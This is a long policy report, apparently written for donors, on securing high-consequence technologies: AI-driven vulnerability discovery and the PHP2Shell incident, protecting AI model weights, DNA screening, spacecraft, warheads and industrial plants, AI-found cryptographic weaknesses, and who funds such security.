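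Both critics have a stake in the issue, since VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Cornelißen runs a small AI scanning project. He says that software projects have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws his project reported, and he credits this to checking reports before he sends them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a donor might achieve more by paying for careful reports than for more scanning.

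### More flaws on record, and how many attackers use

VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws between January and early November. It could attribute only 442 of them to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent.

Attackers use only a small share of recorded flaws, but a growing total can still mean more work for defenders. If the share were 1.4 per cent, attackers would exploit 700 of 50,000 recorded flaws and 1,400 of 100,000.

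VulnCheck knows of attacks that used two of the 442 flaws Anthropic found. At the assumed rate of 1.4 per cent, attackers would have used about six. Garrity treats the low number as evidence that the flaws aren't much use to attackers. It could equally mean that maintainers fixed them in time, and two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### The PHP emergency

The most public test of AI bug-finding came in October 2026, with two flaws in PHP that security researchers named PHP2Shell. PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that if a request hit this limit while PHP was building a piece of internal data, PHP could leave the data unfinished and later treat it as complete. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use this to run programs on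 the server without logging in.

An outside audit had found signs of one of the flaws in 2024. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) explains why nobody fixed it. Each possible repair risked breaking existing websites, making servers easier to crash or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, so work on a repair kept stalling.

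In 2026, researchers examined PHP with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 11 August, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported two flaws in PHP, and the seriousness of an old problem became clear. OpenAI and two other security companies found the same flaws in their own audits. PHP's developers made the fix their top priority and had it ready about ten weeks later.

The secret came out shortly before the release. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies circulated and helped others to develop attacks. The foundation brought the announcement forward by a day to 21 October. Early that morning the software supplier Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, released it to its customers. Attackers could then study the fix to find the flaw while everyone else was still waiting for it.

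Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up. Amazon later gave Lorenc's case some support. In a statement quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, the company said that one of its decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fix, with more in the hours before the official release. Amazon couldn't say whether any of these would have worked on a real system.

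PHP's developers published fixes for the four versions they still supported. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, many of them as a precaution while staff installed the update.

The feared wave of break-ins hadn't happened by the end of October. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, cites a monitoring company that had seen six successful attacks. Tsai relays one explanation from the computer scientist Steve Bagley, which is that an attacker has to reach the same slot in the server's memory with several requests in a row. An attacker can do this on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order.

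The most serious confirmed case involved firewalls that contain PHP. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes an apparently Chinese campaign that combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux to gain full control. The attacker started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 and broke into 24 or 25, depending on the account. Most of the attacks came on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the fix. In nearly every case the attacker only left a back door for later, but at an organisation affiliated with the US government they also stole credentials. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports another breach, at a European government body.

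*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, including one that came from a gap in the October fix.

### Whether attackers gain more

Attackers can use the same AI tools, and they have less work to do because they don't have to write a repair that keeps millions of websites running or persuade anyone to install it. Dream found an AI coding agent and Chinese AI models among the firewall attacker's tools. Cisco Talos, a security research group, describes a criminal gang that uses AI agents to refine attacks that fail at first and to automate its work after a break-in.

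Defenders have other advantages. They can scan private source code that attackers can't see, and developers of the best models can give defenders access first. One fix can protect every user, while attackers have to adapt their attack to each kind of target, as they did in the firewall campaign.

How much fixing flaws helps depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its maintainers fix 100 of them. If an attacker has found five of the 1,000 at random, the chance that the maintainers have fixed all five is about 1 in 100,000, so the fixes have hardly hindered the attacker. But if both sides use similar tools and find the same 100 first, fixing those 100 removes every flaw the attacker has found. Four organisations reported or found the PHP flaws independently in 2026, which suggests that the overlap can be large. A large overlap makes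 fixing flaws more valuable, but it also makes delay more dangerous, because an attacker may soon find the same flaws.

So far, defenders seem to be doing reasonably well where they can install updates quickly. Even in the PHP case, where the secret got out early, the confirmed damage to ordinary websites was small. But this evidence covers only a few months, leaves out unnoticed break-ins, and comes mostly from systems whose owners can update them in an afternoon.

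### How much reaches dangerous machines

AI scanning has found flaws in some components of high-consequence systems. The flaws Anthropic has published include one in wolfSSL, an encryption library common in small devices, that let an attacker forge proof of identity for any server. Others are in Linux, in Firecracker, which cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart, and in open62541, a library for communication between industrial machines. AI-assisted tools also found the flaws in NASA's command console and in CryptoLib.

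Scanning shared software protects a system only if the flaw is in software that someone scans and the system's owner installs the fix. Suppose half of the flaws that an attacker could use against a system are in scanned software, and maintainers fix half of those within a year. An AI company that installs 90 per cent of the fixes removes 22.5 per cent of its flaws. A chemical plant that can install only 10 per cent, because each update means stopping the process, removes 2.5 per cent. The plant's transfer rate relative to the AI company's is one ninth. A satellite in orbit might remove an even smaller share of its flaws.

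Anthropic's open-source scans also don't cover custom software, such as a safety controller's private code or the software in a warhead, so the manufacturer or government has to scan it. The Pentagon has the means to do this through Glasswing, but nobody has said which systems it has examined. Some of the attacks on industrial plants needed few software flaws. In Poland, attackers logged in with default passwords, and at the Saudi refinery, attackers used a workstation that had permission to reprogram the controllers.

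A public fix can increase the danger to a machine whose owner can't update it. The October release revealed weaknesses in PHP to attackers but included no fixes for versions older than 8.2. Greig reports a survey that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive updates. Cisco's researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Somebody might have found the flaws anyway, but publication shortened the time the owners of these machines had to react.

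John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo warned that attackers could search for exposed industrial equipment the way the Chinese campaign searched for firewalls. He advises replacing such equipment if it is no longer supported, and taking it off the network. Owners can take equipment off the network even when there is no fix to install, provided they know which of their machines contain PHP.

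## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The five technologies differ in several ways that largely determine whether a protection that suits one will suit another. For example, taking an old water pump off the network is a good way to protect it if nobody can update it, but doing the same to a satellite would end its mission, because it has no other way to receive commands from its operators. The table gives rough judgements based on the cases.

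| | Main security goal | Can anyone reverse the harm? | How fast can owners patch software? | Number of operators | Likely attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Integrity and availability of commands | Sometimes, but not after a failed deflection | Days on the ground; slowly or never in orbit | Probably hundreds, though very few for a deflection mission | States; a terrorist group or cult in Ruhl's scenarios |
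| AI weights | Confidentiality | No, the owner can't recall a copy | Usually hours or days; not at all in a sealed data centre | A handful of frontier companies | States, criminals, insiders |
| DNA screening | Integrity of the check | A wrong refusal, yes; an outbreak, no | Days for an online service; longer for benchtop machines | Many suppliers, plus laboratories with their own machines | Malicious customers, who may own the machine |
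| Nuclear weapons | Integrity ("never") and availability ("always") | No | Probably years, though current warheads contain little software | Nine governments | Other states, thieves, rogue insiders |
| Industrial plants | Integrity of safety functions, then availability | Lost production, yes; an explosion, no | Often only at planned shutdowns | Many thousands | States, political activists, criminals |

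Spacecraft and industrial plants are the most alike, since both need to protect commands to machinery and are slow to patch. However, engineers can physically reach a plant's equipment, which they usually can't do with a spacecraft after launch. AI companies and nuclear-armed governments are both few in number and face major states as adversaries, but they differ on what should happen when a lock fails.

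The number of operators affects how help can reach them. A small team could talk to every frontier AI company in a month, but there are thousands of plants, and they will mostly get better security through the products they buy.

### Refusing a doubtful command

The table has no column for what a system should do when it can't tell whether a command is genuine, but this explains many of the failures to transfer. Let p be the chance that the command is hostile. Refusing it is the better choice when

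p × loss from accepting a hostile command > (1 − p) × loss from refusing a genuine one

If someone asks to copy model weights to a disk, and a theft would do 10,000 times as much harm as a needless delay, the system should refuse whenever the chance of a theft is above about 1 in 10,000. If a spacecraft receives a command to deflect an asteroid at the last opportunity, obeying a false command and refusing a real one both end in an impact. The losses are equal, so the spacecraft should obey unless the command is more likely to be hostile than genuine.

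A lock that "fails closed" refuses every request when it breaks. This protects secrets well, but on an asteroid deflection mission it could disable the planet's defence. A DNA supplier can hold an order until the fault is fixed, and a plant can usually shut down, but a spacecraft close to an asteroid has no time to wait.

The formula does not account for attackers adapting. If they learn that a spacecraft accepts doubtful commands, they will send doubtful ones. It is better to remove the doubt with stronger authentication and a tested way to recover from faults.

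### Commands and connections

Methods for authenticating commands transfer well between fields. A cryptographic signature or tag can protect a thruster command, a new program for a safety controller or a job for a DNA synthesiser, with little change to the mathematics. The procedure for dealing with a lost key has to be redesigned, however. Operators can send someone to replace a controller in a plant but not on a spacecraft, and a nuclear force has to get codes to its crews while an enemy may be destroying its communications. Authentication does less to protect AI weights from theft, though operators can use signatures to control which programs can read them.

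Isolation depends much more on the setting. An air gap suits model weights and, in many plants, the safety controllers. The US military's building rules go further, requiring contractors to disable all wireless features in control systems, even if that means physically removing the radio, according to the National Academies proceedings. An enclave for model weights could adopt that rule unchanged, but a satellite could not, because it is useless without its radio.

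Isolation can also be harmful. A benchtop DNA synthesiser with no network connection is safe from outside hackers, but the screening service that should be checking its owner's orders can't reach it. The owner is one of the likely attackers, and an air gap could help them avoid screening.

The right direction for a data diode, which lets data flow only one way, depends on what it protects. At a refinery it should let readings out and nothing in, because the danger is a false command. For AI weights the priority is to restrict what goes out, since requests can come in fairly safely but any outgoing data might contain part of the model. A purchasing rule that said only "install one-way links" would be correct for both but would omit the most important decision, which is the direction of the link.

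### Staff and suppliers

Dual authorisation transfers easily to actions that can wait, such as exporting weights, changing a list of hazardous sequences or reprogramming a safety controller during maintenance, but it can be dangerous in an emergency. One redesign requires two people to start a risky action but lets either of them stop it. This works at a plant that can shut down safely, but not on an asteroid deflection mission, where a saboteur would want to stop the mission.

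Another option is to widen the group of people who can approve. If two named officers are each reachable 90 per cent of the time, both are reachable 81 per cent of the time. If any two of five such officers can approve, at least two are reachable 99.95 per cent of the time. However, the number of pairs who could conspire rises from one to ten.

Vetting staff is harder to copy because it depends on legal powers that private companies lack. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues sorts employees into five sensitivity levels. All employees fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances, and the company also interviews those in the top two levels and their references. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A university team building a small satellite would find this scheme far too expensive. For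 a DNA supplier, checking customers is often more important than checking staff.

Checks on suppliers are easier to share, because the same companies sell to many owners. At the National Academies workshop, Sandy Kline said the US armed services have no standard way to examine vendors that supply their buildings. She suggested working with the government's central purchasing agency, which deals with many of the same vendors, so that companies would get one consistent set of questions.

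Different fields could also share tests of delivered equipment. The SL5 draft has companies test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned code. A satellite radio sold by GomSpace's competitor Endurosat would fail this test, as would the Hitachi controllers in Poland whose owners had left signature checking off.

Sampling is better at finding shared faults than at finding targeted tampering. Testing one unit can reveal a fault that every unit has, but if an attacker has altered only 1 per cent of a large shipment, a test of 50 units has about a 39 per cent chance of including an altered one.

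### Verified components and monitoring

The proof for a verified component such as seL4 holds wherever its assumptions do, but engineers have to redo the design around the component for each machine. The component itself seldom does harm, but there is a danger that an owner will treat the proof as a reason to drop other protections.

Monitoring needs people who know what normal activity looks like, which differs between a refinery and a DNA company. Recording events and comparing them across sites transfers well, but automatic responses often don't, because the harm from a mistaken one varies. If SecureDNA cuts off a DNA maker by mistake, some orders arrive late, whereas cutting off a space mission's console during a thruster burn may cause the harm an attacker intended.

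The records also have to leave the protected system. A plant can send them out through a data diode with little risk. In an enclave that holds model weights, they would leave through the same outbound connection that a thief wants to use, so the company has to limit monitoring data along with all other outgoing data.

### Components, methods and people

Security work can carry over from one field to another through components, methods or people. A component such as a kernel or a radio is easy to copy, but every copy has the same flaws. A method has to be applied again each time, which takes more work but spreads fewer flaws. People bring unwritten experience, but also habits that may not suit the new technology.

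The SL5 draft drew on all three. It reuses approved encryption devices and NIST's catalogue. Its contributors include a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and the US Agency for International Development.

The best evidence that a method can make a long jump is RAND's use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to plan a secure AI data centre. STPA comes from safety engineering, where Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it to find accidents that can happen even if no part breaks. It has four steps:

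1. List the losses that the owner can't accept.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what commands each part and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask what would happen if it were missing, if it came when it shouldn't, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon.
4. Work out what could cause each dangerous case, and set rules that prevent it.

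The same questions apply to very different machines. If a thruster command is missing, an asteroid may hit the Earth. If the command that opens a data centre's outlet is missing, some users wait for their answers, but if that command lasts too long, model weights may leak out. An attacker is just one more possible cause to consider in the last step.

Comer and Young started with the data centre's purpose and the losses it had to avoid, whereas security teams often start with a list of threats and choose controls to match. They then cut every step and feature that the purpose didn't require, defined what each controller must and must not do, and repeated the process in more detail. The resulting design has fixed software and few staff, like RAND's sealed data centre. It also tolerates delays and restricts what can physically enter.

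They report that this let executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months, and that considering what users needed settled some security arguments. The evidence is thin, because they give no controlled comparison, the praise they quote comes from an unnamed executive, and nobody has attacked a finished building. The case does show that specialists could apply the method to a problem far from its original use and reach definite decisions.

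They found that adding security controls to a general-purpose system "has limited upside", and they chose a custom design. This weakens the case for sharing finished designs. They also say that only subject specialists could make the analysis both general and accurate, and that a team departing much from the standard procedure needs a facilitator. So the method transferred, but it needed people who knew data centres, and the resulting design would be little use on a spacecraft.

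### The monoculture argument

The main objection to sharing components is that one flaw can defeat everyone who uses them. Seven security specialists made this argument about Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), comparing reliance on it to planting a single crop. Windows then had about 94 per cent of the US market for consumer operating systems. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because the next computer was very likely to be running the same software. Adding more computers of the same kind gave no protection, since the same attack could reach them all. The specialists wanted governments to encourage variety. Their publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, which is a reason for some caution about the choice of Microsoft as the example but doesn't affect the logic.

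They distinguished this kind of cascade from an attack on a unique and indispensable target. They thought a society could protect unique targets by concentrating money and skilled people on them, and that advanced countries had largely done so. Geer and Aucsmith debated the argument in *Monoculture* (2003), where Geer gave the GPS satellites as an example of a unique target.

Most of the systems in the table are closer to a GPS satellite than to a home computer, so a worm is unlikely to spread from a warhead to a DNA synthesiser. But shared parts help an attacker, as the flaw in GomSpace's radios showed. The cases of NASA's console and the Saudi refinery also suggest that people were too confident that rich countries had already secured their unique targets.

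Dave Aucsmith replied that variety has a cost. An airline standardises its fleet because that makes the aircraft cheaper to buy, fly and maintain, even though buying many types would reduce the chance that one design fault grounds them all.

In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) criticised an argument against software monocultures that he had helped to write. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates, and the Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Experts can also secure one system better than less skilled staff can secure two. Biological diversity involves hundreds of varieties, so using two products instead of one gains little. He still considered monocultures dangerous, but thought that protecting the existing ones mattered more.

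The US Air Force faced the question in practice when it decided to put nearly identical software on its desktop computers. The computer scientist Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported on a workshop of experts that he and Ken Birman ran about the plan. They divided attacks into three kinds, which also fit the cases in the table:

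- Configuration attacks exploit bad settings, such as the default passwords in Poland. A standard setup helps here, because experts can get one configuration right.
- Technology attacks exploit mistakes in the software, such as the PHP flaws. A standard setup makes these worse.
- Trust attacks exploit one system's faith in another, as when the Saudi safety controllers accepted programs from a hijacked workstation. Variety can make these worse, since one weak system may open the way to the rest.

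The workshop supported the Air Force's plan, provided that the plan added artificial diversity. For instance, software can arrange its memory differently on each computer, so that an attack written for one arrangement usually fails on another. Birman and Schneider again defended this combination in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). But the workshop had no data on how common each kind of attack was, so its advice rested on the belief that configuration attacks were the most frequent.

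Artificial diversity also has a side effect that matters more for some technologies than for others. A failed attack often crashes the program, so the defence turns a theft or a hijacking into an interruption. An AI company would gladly accept that, but the operator of a spacecraft in the middle of an engine burn might not.

### When variety helps

Whether using a variety of security products helps depends on how many sites the attacker needs to get into. Suppose 100 sites use products that each have a 10 per cent chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If every site uses the same product, the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting into all 100 and otherwise gets into none. If the sites divide equally among ten unrelated products, the chance of getting into all 100 falls to 1 in 10 billion, but the chance of getting into at least ten rises to 65 per cent. The attacker gets into ten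 sites on average in both cases.

Using ten different security products instead of one makes it more likely that some product will be breached, but limits how many sites each breach affects. This is a good trade for wind farms, because a grid can survive the loss of ten farms more easily than the loss of 100. It may be a bad one for companies holding equally dangerous AI models, because a thief needs only one copy. The same applies to DNA suppliers, since a malicious customer needs only one careless supplier. The argument against monoculture is therefore weaker for some high-consequence systems than for the home computers it was originally about, especially if pooling the money makes the common product better than any of the ten would have been.

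Variety within a single defence works differently from variety across sites, because the attacker has to beat every layer. The SL5 draft's paired encryption devices and a warhead's two dissimilar sets of safety links both work this way. The draft also calls for diverse suppliers of critical parts where the market allows. This makes one supplier's failure less likely to stop work, but each extra supplier also needs watching. A sensible diversity rule would prioritise different layers in series over a different product at every site.

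### The cryptographic findings of late 2026

The technologies share the most in cryptography. AI models have recently found weaknesses in it, mainly in public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without any earlier contact and lets a machine check who signed a message. Much of it uses RSA or elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. In 2024 NIST published the first replacements meant to resist quantum computers. The most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

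Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, reported that an AI model had helped find two attacks. One seriously weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and the other targeted a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

The November result was closer to the standards themselves. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on structured lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions, and a structured one has repeating patterns that make the calculations faster but might also give an attacker something to exploit. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The algorithm's running time grows far more slowly than expected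 as the lattice's pieces get bigger.

If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it takes n raised to the power log₂ n, the same doubling raises the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The new algorithm grows in this slower way, but the simplified formula omits other factors that make the number of steps enormous at the sizes people use. CIRG says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the algorithm to break the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks would take less computation, and those are already impractical. The standards also get their extra strength by adding more pieces of size 256 rather than using bigger pieces, so the slower growth doesn't apply to them directly.

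Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says more vividly in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers and none on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. But CIRG expects improvements to the algorithm soon and doesn't know whether they will threaten the standards in practice. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

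A separate discovery may matter sooner, although its details are secret. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency told the owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to the new standards.

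Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, tried to work out what the companies had found. The NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA or the larger curve P-384, both of which the agency allows as stopgaps. He infers that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies mentioned no advance in quantum ones. Bellovin reads the advice similarly. But Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who has been briefed and says to assume that RSA is affected too. Until someone publishes the details, it is safest to treat RSA and P-384 as temporary.

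### One set of standards for every technology

US agencies have to use NIST's cryptographic standards, and NIST says that many other governments and industry bodies also adopt them. Manufacturers then build them into ordinary products. AI companies use such cryptography to check programs before they run, DNA suppliers to connect to a screening service, plants to check new firmware, and space agencies to protect their ground networks. The NSA's current rules for the most sensitive US military systems allow only ML-KEM and ML-DSA for general use. Schneider's workshop report warned that "standards constitute a monoculture", and cryptography may be the clearest example.

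Some protections don't share the weakness. Even if elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, a relief valve would still open under excess pressure and a warhead's weak link would still melt in a fire. Many spacecraft commands carry authentication tags made with a shared secret key, a different kind of cryptography from the algorithms on the NSA's list.

The same broken algorithm would harm the five technologies in different ways. It can expose secrets sent before the break, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and read it after finding a way to break the key exchange. Upgrading later won't protect the recording. Stolen AI weights may be obsolete within a few years, but Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, and weapon designs are plausibly among them.

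Attackers can't forge commands retroactively, so the danger begins when forgery becomes possible and lasts as long as any machine accepts the old signatures. Valsorda points out that a system isn't safe until its owner has removed every old key it trusts. An online screening service might do that in weeks, but a satellite whose hardware contains the old key may never be able to.

The new signatures are also much longer. A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, and the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420. Over a radio link of 9,600 bits per second, the first needs about a twentieth of a second to send and the second about two seconds. That delay hardly matters for a software update, but it is a nuisance when added to every command during a pass of a few minutes.

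CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes with different mathematical foundations. One widely available hybrid for key agreement combines an elliptic-curve scheme with ML-KEM, and an attacker has to break both. The NSA used to discourage hybrids but now accepts this one because so many products already support it. Hybrid signatures need more care, because an attacker has to forge both the old and the new signature only if the machine checking them requires both. If it accepts either one, forging the weaker signature is enough.

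CIRG also wants NIST to standardise more schemes of different designs, even less efficient ones, and engineers to make schemes easy to replace. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines the second aim, "crypto agility", as the ability to change algorithms in software, hardware and firmware without losing security or interrupting operations. Crypto agility conflicts with the fixed software in RAND's sealed data centre, though the owner can at least send someone in to replace a device. A satellite's designers have to decide before launch whether to include a way to change the algorithm, which would also give attackers another way in.

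The work of replacing old cryptography also depends on a few people at NIST. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out in October which standards must be retired and what should replace them. Federal agencies expect to start retiring older methods such as RSA by 2030. But an official told CyberScoop that NIST had made its progress "in spite of the loss" of staff, and that its queue would be in much better shape if those people had stayed.

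## Who pays for this security now

NIST's cryptographic standards are free to use because American taxpayers pay the people who write them. The owners of dangerous technologies pay for most of those technologies' other protection. Donors almost certainly contribute far less, mainly for AI and DNA screening, but their spending is easier to see because they often publish their grants.

A small share of funding from donors can make a field look more neglected than it is. If donors gave $500,000 a year to warhead security while a government spent $500 million, the donors' share would be 0.1 per cent, but this wouldn't show that the field was short of money.

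### Spacecraft, warheads and plants

Governments pay to secure nuclear weapons, and would probably pay to secure an asteroid deflection mission. NASA's $80 billion for major projects covers whole missions, and the NNSA's spending on warheads also covers more than security, so neither is a useful measure of security spending. Detailed agency accounts may list security costs separately, so a donor should check them before concluding that either field needs charity. Private satellite operators pay for much of their security through the parts they buy. When a university team picks a cheap radio, it also sets part of its security budget, perhaps unintentionally.

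The owners of industrial plants buy their own controllers and hire their own staff. Governments issue warnings and investigate attacks, as CERT Polska did after the attacks in Poland. Calculating a worldwide total would mean adding up the budgets of many thousands of owners. In one published donation, Craig Newmark Philanthropies gave the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, $3.2 million over two years for a project to protect critical infrastructure in the United States. At $1.6 million a year, the donation can pay for advice and organising, but not for new equipment at thousands of sites.

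Abbey Chaver works at Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, she describes critical infrastructure as important but relatively well supplied with money, talent and attention. She estimates that 150 to 200 people contribute to its security, at organisations such as DARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Her survey concerned security problems connected with advanced AI, so this estimate can't include everyone who protects a power station or refinery.

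### Why AI companies may spend too little

AI companies pay to protect their own weights, but they have reasons to spend less than would be best for everyone else. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), points out that a company bears only part of the harm from an attack. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and a $300 million defence would make it 10 percentage points less likely. The defence would save society an expected $1 billion, but only $100 million of that would go to the company, so the company wouldn't buy it.

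Competition makes this worse, because a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Chaver notes that RAND's study of model weights now appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. This is a success for the research, but a company can cite RAND's scale without promising to reach its highest level.

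### Donors and AI security

Chaver's shortlist has five problems that she thinks need more people:

- keeping models secret and unaltered;
- controlling who may use dangerous abilities;
- verifying what computing power is being used for;
- getting useful work from AI models that nobody fully trusts;
- preventing, detecting and stopping AI systems that run without permission.

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have contributed significantly to work on these problems, equivalent to 40 to 60 people working full time. If each full-time worker cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $12 million to $18 million a year. She calls her investigation "relatively shallow" and says her views are not her employer's.

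By comparison, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists eleven funders whose AI safety giving totalled roughly $550 million in 2025 and is expected to reach $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of its figures are guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another. Even so, the work on Chaver's shortlist would cost about 1 per cent of the 2026 total.

More money may not fix the problem quickly. Chaver thinks the main shortage is experienced people, such as security engineers from large cloud companies or national security agencies. She also sees a gap between policy researchers, who propose defences, and AI companies, which need finished ones. Few outside organisations do the engineering needed to turn those proposals into finished defences.

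RAND, the best-known of the policy researchers, paid for its August study of sealed data centres with operating income and philanthropic gifts, but didn't say how much the study cost. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a $6 million gift that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, allocated to the centre. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists another $1.02 million for it. Both sums support the centre in general, so they don't show how much it spent on protecting model weights.

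The Security Level 5 (SL5) Task Force began at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes about 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and government, who worked on technical problems and on ways to get companies to adopt the solutions. The group's director, Lisa Thiergart, now runs Security Level 5 as a separate organisation. MATS, an AI safety research programme, reports in its profile *Lisa Thiergart* that more than 100 security specialists have taken part and that her team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies.

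The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended $439,000 for Security Level 5 in 2026. About $405,000 was to come from Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving. At $200,000 a person, the grant would employ two engineers for a year. Security Level 5 may have other income, and its participants' employers presumably pay for much of their time. But the grant is only about 0.04% of the $1 billion that the draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker might spend on one operation.

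### A national programme for SL5

Nevo wants the US government to pay for much of the work that companies and donors leave undone. The White House would coordinate a two- to three-year sprint. DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and verify it, and would help the National Science Foundation fund tamper-resistant hardware. The Department of Commerce would trace where AI hardware and software come from. Other agencies would develop staff screening and share threat intelligence.

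Construction is the most expensive part. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would first build small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow. The government would own them and operate them with private partners, as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Nevo says the full-scale centres would need "tens of billions" of dollars but gives no budget for the earlier steps.

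Construction alone would cost $20 billion at the low end of that range, about 11 times what the eleven AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Donors therefore can't build these facilities for the country, but they can pay for designs, prototypes and standards, which would make it easier for a government to start building if it decided to. Nevo also says each proposed measure would be worth taking even without the full national programme.

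### Paying for DNA screening

DNA manufacturers pay the staff who examine suspicious orders, while donors have paid for some of the free software and shared standards. In 2025, SFF recommended $1.5 million for SecureDNA, equal to about three-fifths of the roughly $2.5 million that biosecurity as a whole received in that round (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025). In 2026, SFF recommended only $692,000. Other donors may have made up the difference, but such a large change is awkward for a service that has to run every day.

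Money for standards is just as uncertain. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium turns broad lists of dangerous organisms into instructions about particular genetic sequences that screening companies can use directly. In Manifund's *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* (2026), the consortium asked for $162,500 to $539,800 to fund another year's work. It also receives members' fees and a matching grant from Sentinel Bio, and Founders Pledge supports its host organisation, IBBIS. On Manifund, the consortium warned that the money would last only until the end of 2026, which is just after the US government announced stricter screening rules.

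Government pays for part of the testing. In August 2025, NIST began a monthly test with SecureDNA, IBBIS and the research organisation MITRE. DNA suppliers can get a set of 1,000 sequences, mark the ones they would flag and return their answers for scoring. The set contains 200 known hazards, 200 known harmless sequences and 600 others that don't count towards the score. The test is a cheap way to compare many suppliers' software, but it doesn't show whether their staff would question a suspicious customer.

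### Ten years of broad cybersecurity grants

The Hewlett Foundation has already tried funding cybersecurity broadly. Its Cyber Initiative spent $163.6 million from 2014 to 2023, including funding for 344 grants. It aimed to train people in both technology and policy, and to support the institutions that would employ them. "Cyber" included privacy, encryption, surveillance and internet governance as well as computer security.

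The foundation started with $15 million each for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Together, these grants made up more than a quarter of all the spending. The foundation later gave larger and more flexible grants to a few think tanks, and paid for training for journalists reporting on the subject.

In the Hewlett Foundation's *Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation Executive Summary* (2023), an outside firm, Informing Change, reviewed the initiative favourably. The firm found that the field had become stronger and better connected, with more students in cyber policy programmes and better-informed journalists. It gave part of the credit to Hewlett's decision to fund organisations across the field instead of choosing particular issues, which is similar to Ruhl's argument for general work.

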